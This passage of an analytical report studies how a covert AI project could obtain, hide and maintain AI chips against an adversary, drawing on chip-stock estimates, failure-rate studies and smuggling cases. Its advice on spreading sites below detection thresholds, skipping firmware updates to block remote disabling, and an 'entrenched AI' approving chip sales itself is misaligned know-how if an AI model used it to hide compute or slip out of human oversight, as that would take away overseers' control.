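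The chips are also physically concentrated. Epoch AI lists five US campuses that together hold about 4.9 million H100e, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has nearly 1.5 million. Nobody could move or hide a campus of that size. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana.

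China is the main exception to American ownership. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of another 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips. Together these make up about 9% of the world total, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data. At Level 1, China's chips might stay out of the adversary's hands. But they are largely in companies and data centres that a government can count, so they would be more useful to a Chinese state project than to a small secret one.

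### The chips nobody has mapped

The 3.2 million H100e in the last row are the most promising for a covert project, but many of them are in large data centres as well. Excluding smuggled chips leaves about 2.5 million. Epoch AI thinks that most of these may belong to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens of neoclouds. Government-backed national projects are another large group of owners. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

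If neoclouds and national projects hold about 60% of the 2.5 million H100e, then universities, ordinary companies, laboratories and private owners hold the remaining roughly 1 million, or 5% of the world total. The 60% is a guess, and these small owners could easily hold half or twice as much.

Chips held by small owners are harder to seize because they are spread across many places. A university department might have eight H100s in a basement, and a bankrupt start-up might have sold its servers to a dealer who kept poor records. An adversary would have to visit each address, and some of the addresses would be wrong. Small owners are also the most likely to keep a chip after a large company would have replaced it.

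Older chips are numerous, but each is much less powerful than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, which together equal only 280,000 H100e. A project could meet the low requirement of 1,500 H100e with about 4,800 A100s. The middle requirement would take 127,000 A100s, or one in seven of those sold in that period, and dealers would probably notice someone buying that many.

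### Gaming cards as a reserve

Gaming graphics cards, which millions of people own, can also train AI models. They do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, but Epoch AI doesn't count them. If 100 million fairly recent cards still work and the average card is a thirtieth as fast as an H100, they add up to about 3.3 million H100e, a tenth of the AI chip stock of mid-2026. Both inputs are rough guesses, but on paper these cards are the largest dispersed reserve in the world.

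In practice, a project could use little of it for training a large model. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but only 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip has to store each parameter, the correction to it, and several high-precision numbers that the training method keeps between steps. One card therefore has room for:

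24 × 10⁹ bytes / 16 bytes per parameter = 1.5 billion parameters

Intermediate results also take up memory, so the real limit is lower. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need at least 48 such cards for a single copy.

Those 48 cards would have to exchange data constantly. H100s in the same server can send each other about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction over dedicated links. The RTX 4090 has no such links and uses the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 32 gigabytes per second. Cards in different homes would have only an internet connection, which is hundreds of times slower than the slot. DiLoCo works over slow links, but each site normally needs a whole copy of the model, and one or two cards could not hold a large one.

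Gaming cards are much better at running models than at training them. The best open models that fit on a consumer card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A project could use gaming cards for work that is easy to split across many machines, such as running small agents and generating training data, and keep its few AI accelerators for the final training run.

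The number of cards needed is also a problem. Matching the raw speed of 1,500 H100s would take about 9,000 RTX 4090s, drawing around 4 megawatts. A patient buyer might collect that many second-hand. Matching 40,000 H100s would take 240,000 cards and over 100 megawatts. Volunteers could spread that load across their homes, where it would look like gaming, but a project involving 240,000 people would not stay secret for long.

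### What share would have to go missing?

The table below compares the three requirements with the mid-2026 stock. It assumes that small owners still hold 5% of the total, or about 1.65 million H100e.

| Requirement (H100e) | In B300 chips | Share of all AI chips | Share of small owners' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 600 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 16,000 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 2 million | 790,000 | 6% | 120% |

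The low requirement would fit in eight or nine of Nvidia's standard racks, which hold 72 B300s each, and would use between 1 and 2 megawatts. The middle requirement is about one chip in 800. The high requirement is more than all the small owners have combined.

Errors in the public estimates are far larger than the first two amounts. Epoch AI's interval for the B300s sold in one quarter of 2025 is about 450,000 H100e wide, eleven times the middle requirement. Even for CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity every quarter, the interval is 55,000 H100e wide. Somebody could remove 40,000 H100e from the world's stock without any outside analyst seeing a change in the total. A change of two million H100e might also go unnoticed in the total, since a 10% error would be 3.3 million. But two million H100e of B300s would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2, so people would find them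 by other means.

That comparison is only partly encouraging, because an adversary can be unsure of the total and still know about a particular chip. Nvidia could notice that a customer never received a shipment without knowing how many chips exist. At Level 2 an adversary holds the sales records, so its error could be close to zero for chips still with their first buyers. It would know less about chips that had changed hands several times or that an owner had reported as broken. The error in public estimates is therefore a fairly good guide to the adversary's uncertainty at Level 1 but a poor one at Level 2.

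Analysts without those records are also getting better at finding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of world capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of world capacity across 86 sites, using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. An adversary could do the same work with far more staff and better images.

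A project that put the middle requirement in one building would be large enough for human analysts to find, since Epoch AI lists sites in Texas and Indonesia that each had about 40,000 H100e during 2025. The smallest working site in the same data had 7,800 H100e, five times the low requirement. Splitting 40,000 H100e among ten or twenty sites would put only 2,000 to 4,000 at each, fewer than at that smallest site.

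### A hoard shrinks while it sits still

A hoard of fixed size loses weight relative to the rest of the world's chips every month. If H is the size of the hoard, S the world stock when the project collects it, and g the yearly growth of that stock, then after t years:

hoard's share = H / (S × gᵗ)

With g at 2.6, a hoard's share of the world total halves about every nine months. For a hoard of 2 million H100e, that share would fall from 6% in mid-2026 to 2.3% a year later and 0.9% after two years. For a hoard of 40,000, it would fall from 0.12% to 0.02% over the same two years.

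Growth in chip sales may slow. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown that may just reflect a gap between chip generations. Spending on AI data centres is also approaching $1 trillion a year, so this pace can't continue for long unless the economy grows unusually fast. But slower growth would only slightly help the hoard keep its share of the world stock. If the recent growth rate held, chip companies sold about 7 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026. Even if sales stayed at that level, the world stock would reach about 90 million by mid-2028, and the hoard's share would fall by almost two-thirds.

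How much this matters depends on the project's goal. If the project needs a fixed level of ability, 40,000 H100e can do the same work in 2028 as in 2026, if the chips still work. Growth also makes the chips easier to take, because 40,000 H100e was 2.5% of everything sold by the end of 2023 and 0.2% two years later. A larger market has more resellers, more surplus equipment and more mistakes in its records. A project that needs to stay near parity with the adversary does not benefit in this way.

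A stockpile's share of world capacity falls faster when measured by how many AI agents it can run, which matters for a project that plans to fight with large numbers of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing capacity, probably because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. At that rate, the share held by a stockpile from mid-2026 would fall by about 95% by mid-2028.

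## How long would hoarded chips keep working?

A hoard also shrinks in absolute terms, because chips fail and a covert project can't buy replacements. Estimates of the failure rate range from under 1% of chips a year to nearly all of them within three years. The lower estimates are supported by much stronger evidence.

### Economic life and physical life

Owners of large data centres often replace a chip long before it breaks. A chip's economic life ends when a newer one does the same work so much more cheaply that the old one is no longer worth the electricity and space it uses. Its physical life lasts until it stops working and nobody can fix it.

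Chips have a short economic life at the top of the AI industry. For chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last time a developer used it for one of the ten largest models of the day. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak of over $8 to about $2.10 in December 2025, little more than the cost of running it. Even a chip in perfect condition is worth almost nothing to its owner once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output.

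This mostly helps a covert project, which has no customers to lose and can buy chips that others discard. A chip's economic life matters to such a project mainly because older chips use more electricity for the same work. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, repeats an estimate that Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 on twice the power. By that estimate, a project using A100s would draw two and a half times as much power as one doing the same work with B100s, and power use is hard to hide. A project that can't get B100s would still benefit from keeping its A100s.

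### The claim of one to three years

The most pessimistic figure comes from an unnamed architect at Alphabet, quoted in Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. The architect said that a GPU at the 60–70% utilisation common in cloud data centres will last one or two years, or three at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like an interview by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Insiders paid this way have an incentive to sound confident, and the architect gave no failure counts.

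Operators report longer lifespans. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and that Google has described eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a research note written to help plan data centres in orbit, adds that Microsoft's cloud ran Nvidia K80s for nine years and P100s for seven. These reports rule out three years as a maximum, but they don't give a failure rate because none of the companies said how many chips failed. The architect may have been thinking of economic life, which would fit Epoch AI's figures fairly well.

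### What Meta's interruptions add up to

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, covers 54 days of the run and counts 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Shilov takes the 148 that Meta put down to faulty GPUs and the 72 it put down to faulty high-bandwidth memory, and scales them up to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% a year

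But this figure counts stopped jobs, and a job can stop without any chip dying. The chips in a large run work in step, so a memory error in one halts them all, and that chip is often fine afterwards. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting such jobs quickly, cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and another study, on 256 GPUs, in which it fixed 73%. Some of the remaining failures would have needed only a reset.

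*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* assumes that roughly half of the GPU faults needed a new chip and estimates a failure rate of 4% a year, with a range of 2.5% to 6%. It bases this partly on the fact that Meta's staff had to make a significant intervention only three times in the 54 days. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Meta's software could remove a broken server from the job automatically, and somebody might still have had to replace a chip in it later. The 4% is best treated as an informed guess.

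Meta's later figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, the paper's table of causes covers about ten weeks, and Shilov's method would give a GPU failure rate of roughly 3% a year. Some of the faults listed under PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, were also GPU faults, and including the whole PCIe category would raise the rate to 5%. Meta achieved these lower figures partly by aggressively isolating faulty GPUs, which is easier for a company with spares.

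### Counting replacements on Delta

Replacement records are better evidence than interruption counts, but they are scarce. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s over 895 days because they would not start, and two of its 608 H100s over 146 days because of memory faults. The annual replacement rates were therefore about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s.

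Two failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval for the H100s runs from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta also ran its chips under mild conditions. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept their mean temperatures at 40°C or below. Staff had already replaced faulty hardware during a testing period in which errors were about ten times as frequent. A covert project that ran its chips at full utilisation with poor cooling should expect a higher failure rate.

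The H100's weak point was its memory. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU as on the A100, though they still occurred only about once per H100 every ten years. When a row of memory goes bad, the chip can substitute a spare row at its next reset. The H100s on Delta had the same number of spare rows as the A100s (512) but 2.4 times as much memory, and eight substitutions failed during the study. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* counts all eight as permanent failures, a rate of 3.3% a year, but staff replaced only two chips. Still, chips use up their spare rows as they age, and the 146-day study was too short to show how this affects failure rates.

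### Two supercomputers with the same GPU

The best evidence on ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports about one failure a week at first, or around 0.3% of the GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in mid-2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate that would have taken out 23% of its GPUs in a year.

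The cause was a manufacturing fault on the circuit card, which heat and age brought out. The GPU chip itself was sound. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, many of them because a model predicted they would fail. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 GPUs of the older batch. Many of these failures came at around three and a half years of service, and memory errors had a second peak.

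Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of this history in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Dividing the 4,220 failures by that total gives about 4% a year, which matches the guess for H100s, though probably by coincidence. Titan's annual failure rate was far below 4% for more than two years and then far above it.

Cooling made a large difference. Air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom and warmed as it rose, and GPUs in the top cages failed sooner. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cages still worked after three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in the best positions in those cages and above 60% in the worst.

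Blue Waters, a supercomputer in Illinois, used the same GPU model as Titan, mostly from the same manufacturing batch. Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* that staff replaced only 123 of about 4,200 GPUs in more than eight years, or roughly 0.4% a year. Two-thirds of the GPU faults needed only a reboot. The paper doesn't explain why Blue Waters did so much better than Titan. Different cooling is a plausible reason, but a project that bought one batch of chips could not know in advance which of the two failure rates to expect. Buying from several batches would spread that risk.

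### How fast would the hoard shrink?

If a fraction p of the working chips fails for good each year, a hoard of N chips decays like this:

working chips after t years = N × (1 − p)ᵗ

| Yearly failures | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Needed at the start to have 40,000 after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Replacements on Blue Waters and of Delta's A100s | 98% | 96% | 41,000 |
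| 4% | Informed guess for H100s | 82% | 66% | 49,000 |
| 9% | Every GPU and memory fault in the Llama 3 run | 62% | 39% | 64,000 |

A project that started using its chips immediately would lose less than the table suggests, because most chips would be working for most of the time. Over five years, a hoard would deliver about 90% of its full computation if 4% of chips failed each year, and about 80% if 9% did. Either loss is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the project needs.

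The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, and Titan is a warning against relying on that. Engineers often describe ageing with a Weibull distribution:

share surviving = exp(−(t / η)ᵏ)

Here η sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes with age. With k = 1 the rate is constant, and with k = 2 it rises in proportion to age. If 82% of chips survive five years, 66% would be left at ten years with k = 1 but only 44% with k = 2. If 62% survive five years, as in the last row, the ten-year figures would be 39% with k = 1 and 15% with k = 2.

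Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in GPU errors with age on the Delta supercomputer. On the Blue Waters supercomputer, the GPU failure rate rose modestly and then stayed roughly flat from 2018 to 2021. But the oldest H100s are only about four years old, so nobody has seen how they hold up at ten. Planning for five years of use with a fifth more chips than needed looks reasonable, but planning for ten would be a gamble.

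### The rest of the machine

The chips also need working servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2–5% a month across its AI infrastructure, many of which needed repair by the vendor. That is far higher than any credible rate for GPUs alone. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 24,000 A100s at Meta and stresses that one bad server can repeatedly ruin a large job until somebody removes it. GPUs were the root cause in only 28% of the servers that kept doing this, according to figures in *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*. Ordinary memory modules caused 21% and PCIe faults 15%, with the rest spread over network cards, power supplies and other parts.

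Mechanical parts lasted surprisingly well on Blue Waters. Each of its 288 compute racks depended on one large blower, and only ten blowers failed in eight years. Six times, a power supply failed with an electrical arc that tripped the building's breaker and took down a rack. The cooling system needed more attention, and staff eventually replaced all the pump gaskets and valve control arms. A project should stock such parts early. They are cheap and have many ordinary uses, so buying them would attract less notice than buying accelerators.

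Network parts matter more as a cluster grows. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. Counting every kind of fault, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. At the same rate per chip, a hidden site with 2,000 chips would have one about every 15 hours. Splitting the hoard among many sites therefore helps with reliability as well as hiding, and saving the model often would keep the lost time small.

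Drivers and firmware (the software built into hardware) can fail too. A firmware bug in Meta's storage drives left some of them unable to accept new data. Updates fix faults like this one but also introduce new ones. On Blue Waters, software caused most system-wide outages in the first three years, and outages became rarer as staff updated less often. A project could keep an offline copy of a working set of drivers and never update it. This would also close one route an adversary might use to disable the chips remotely.

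Some broken chips keep running but give wrong answers, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, just seven servers caused 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers, and each took several hours to several days to diagnose. Meta responded by running the same short piece of training on a server more than once and comparing the results. A small team could do this too, though it would take some computing time. It would need to, because undetected corruption could spoil months of training.

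### Repair without the manufacturer

Data centres rely on manufacturers for difficult repairs. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, says that how quickly broken servers returned to use depended mainly on the vendor's servicing schedule. A covert project would have no such service. At Level 2 (control of all chipmaking and its records), a request for a part or a repair could reveal the serial number of a missing chip.

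Independent repair is possible, though. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing Nvidia AI chips that US rules ban from the country, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. A hoard of 40,000 chips failing at 9% a year would lose about 300 a month at first, so one shop with that capacity could keep up if every fault were repairable. But those firms work fairly openly in a country with a huge trade in electronic parts. A hidden workshop would have fewer suppliers and fewer skilled people for the same work.

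It also could not fix everything. Technicians can replace a fan, a connector or a failed component on a circuit card. Titan's GPUs mostly failed because of parts on the card, but even Oak Ridge found the fault too hard to repair and replaced whole modules. The memory on an H100 sits in the same package as the computing die, and separating them would take something close to a packaging plant. Delta's staff replaced two H100s, both because of memory faults, so the most likely permanent fault may also be the hardest to repair.

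Cannibalising servers for parts avoids much of this difficulty. If a server's main board fails, its eight GPUs can replace dead ones in other servers of the same design. Blue Waters relied on this method to keep running after production of its hardware had stopped. The manufacturer placed on site several complete racks that other customers had retired, and Bode and colleagues expected the parts to last for years. A project should therefore collect whole servers of one or two common designs, since a varied hoard would have fewer interchangeable parts.

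A hoarder should also keep its less reliable chips out of the main training run. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's old GPUs would run for 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on 4,000 replacement GPUs. A job split equally between old and replacement GPUs would run for only 18.5 hours. The less reliable chips could still generate training data or run small experiments, where a failure interrupts little other work.

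### Does storage preserve chips?

A chip stored in a sealed box is easier to hide because it draws no power and gives off no heat. Storage should also help preserve the hardware, since heat was the main contributor to failures on Titan and the wear caused by electric current stops when the current does. This conclusion rests on how electronics fail in general, because nobody seems to have published survival figures for AI accelerators after years in storage.

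Leaving chips switched on but idle is less promising. Use of the GPUs on Blue Waters dropped sharply after the start of 2020, yet their failure rate stayed about the same, and Bode and colleagues concluded that age mattered more than load. The lighter load may have helped so little because the GPUs stayed powered on. Switching chips on and off every day is also risky, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a GPU and its board.

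Some parts deteriorate even in storage. Moisture corrodes contacts, certain capacitors in power supplies dry out, rubber seals harden, and solid-state drives slowly lose their data without power. Dry, sealed packaging protects against moisture, and spare parts and extra copies of the data address most of the other problems. The project should test everything before storing it. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* reports that Microsoft found about 10% of the servers defective while building one large A100 cluster. A few weeks of hard use would expose many such faults while the project could still find replacements.

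Stored chips compute nothing, and the adversary's stock would grow in the meantime, so storage makes most sense for spares. If 4% of chips fail each year, a project that wants to keep 40,000 running for five years could store about 8,000 more to replace those that fail.

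## What does chip smuggling to China show?

The best evidence on whether a covert project could get new AI chips comes from China, where buyers have obtained hundreds of thousands of them in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, more than 16 times the middle requirement of 40,000. But the smugglers only had to get past a small government agency, and they had a large country ready to receive the chips.

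The US Commerce Department introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Companies needed a licence to send chips such as the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Commerce required a licence for those too in April 2025. The US lifted the H20 restriction that July, but China then limited H20 imports itself. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that on 16 November 2026 Commerce announced it would also require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the US.

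### From known cases to an estimate

Epoch AI starts with 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. One involves servers from Supermicro, a US manufacturer, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s.

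Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI allows for this by counting between half and all of the Supermicro chips, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's. It also assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. It then divides by the share of smuggling that ever becomes public:

total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that really reached China / share detected

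The median for the share detected is about 25%. With the middle of each range, the known cases shrink from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e, and a rough version of the sum is:

190,000 × 0.8 / 0.245 ≈ 620,000 H100e

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and gets a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI chose 25% partly because research suggests detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier sales. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI gives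 the top of its range for the rate as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

A separate estimate starts from the market inside China, where dealers sell smuggled chips fairly openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and one vendor described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 146,000. A few very large sellers would raise it further.

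For 2025, the model also allows for much larger dealers during the months when the H20 was off the market. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, including about $400 million from one seller. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two sets of simulated results. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, and the 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The combined interval is narrower than either original because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. It may be too narrow, because five of the 12 cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods depend on the same few newspapers. If the press has missed some kind of smuggling altogether, both estimates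 will be too low.

### Do other estimates agree?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report models two kinds of smuggling: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of their stock to China. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for the same year. The two estimates differ more in computing capacity, with 159,000 H100e for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS, mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were A100s.

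The agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI took its number of sellers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100e. All three use versions of one method, so a mistake in the CNAS estimate would affect them all.

In its one separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

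Much less smuggling shows up in official records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its total is a minimum. Smugglers control what goes into trade records, so outsiders can learn little about smuggling from them.

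These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS model, thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). A covert project could also rent chips, but the data centre's owner could cut off its access at any time.

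### The Supermicro servers

The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretended to be their final user. Brokers then sent many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

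Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same average price and mix of chips, the $510 million would cover about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. About three weeks of smuggling would therefore have supplied nearly three-quarters of the covert project's middle requirement.

The size of the orders attracted attention inside Supermicro, and its compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors also say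 the group reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and that security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them.

The replicas could not hide that the buyer lacked enough data centre space for all the servers it was ordering, and it allegedly needed false leases to explain where they would go. A covert project buying through a front company would face the same problem, since the front would need a building and a power supply to match its orders.

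Sun has since pleaded guilty, so the outline of the scheme is fairly certain. Its scale is less certain, because the only firm figure prosecutors give is the $510 million. They say more loosely that most of the other servers also went to China.

### Megaspeed's unaccounted chips

The main evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia listed at its sites. The company imported at least 136,000 between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's list of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 were mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and would equal about 111,000 H100e.

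Chips can be missing from a list for innocent reasons. They may be in a warehouse, for example, waiting for a data centre to open. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, as Grunewald notes, so it had a reason to buy on this scale even if it smuggled nothing.

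The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's own monitoring picked up suspicious activity in 2024. In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but reports up to late November 2026 mention no US charges. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

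Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that more hardware arrived afterwards. At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier imports, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, though newer chips cost more. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, so its refusal to sell does not automatically bind every company that has stock.

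In November 2026 the US put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. This report makes diversion more plausible, but it doesn't show that the chips in Shanghai came from the missing 50,000.

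Megaspeed accounts for about 40% of the known cases. If none of its chips were smuggled, the rough sum above would fall from 620,000 H100e to about 440,000, which is still eleven times the middle requirement.

### An insider at Nvidia

A smaller case in Taiwan is closer to what a covert project might try. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two people from Supermicro's Taiwan unit. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forging documents, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The ninth allegedly siphoned money from a distributor involved in the deals.

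The group allegedly ordered 130 servers with B300 chips and claimed they were for a rented site in Taiwan. Seventy-four reached China, most of them through other countries. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in a shipment of the other 56 and stopped it. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 carried 592 B300s, or about 1,480 H100e, just under the covert project's low requirement of 1,500.

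Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that company staff were supposed to visit any customer that bought more than eight such servers. Prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. Such a rule offers little protection when whoever approves the sale is part of the scheme. An entrenched AI that kept human managers would face the same risk, but it could remove much of that risk by approving the sales itself.

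Supermicro says that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of its two former employees. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The accusations remain unproven, since no court has yet reported a verdict.

### US prosecutions up to December 2026

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases at the start of December 2026. The cases have so far led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The table gives the latest reported step in the main cases and in two others that were in the news in 2026.

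| Case | Alleged scale | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (New York) | $2.5 billion of servers | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Hao Global (Houston) | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | 400 A100s, plus two failed shipments | Charges in 2025 |
| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | About 1,600 chips | Charges in 2025 |
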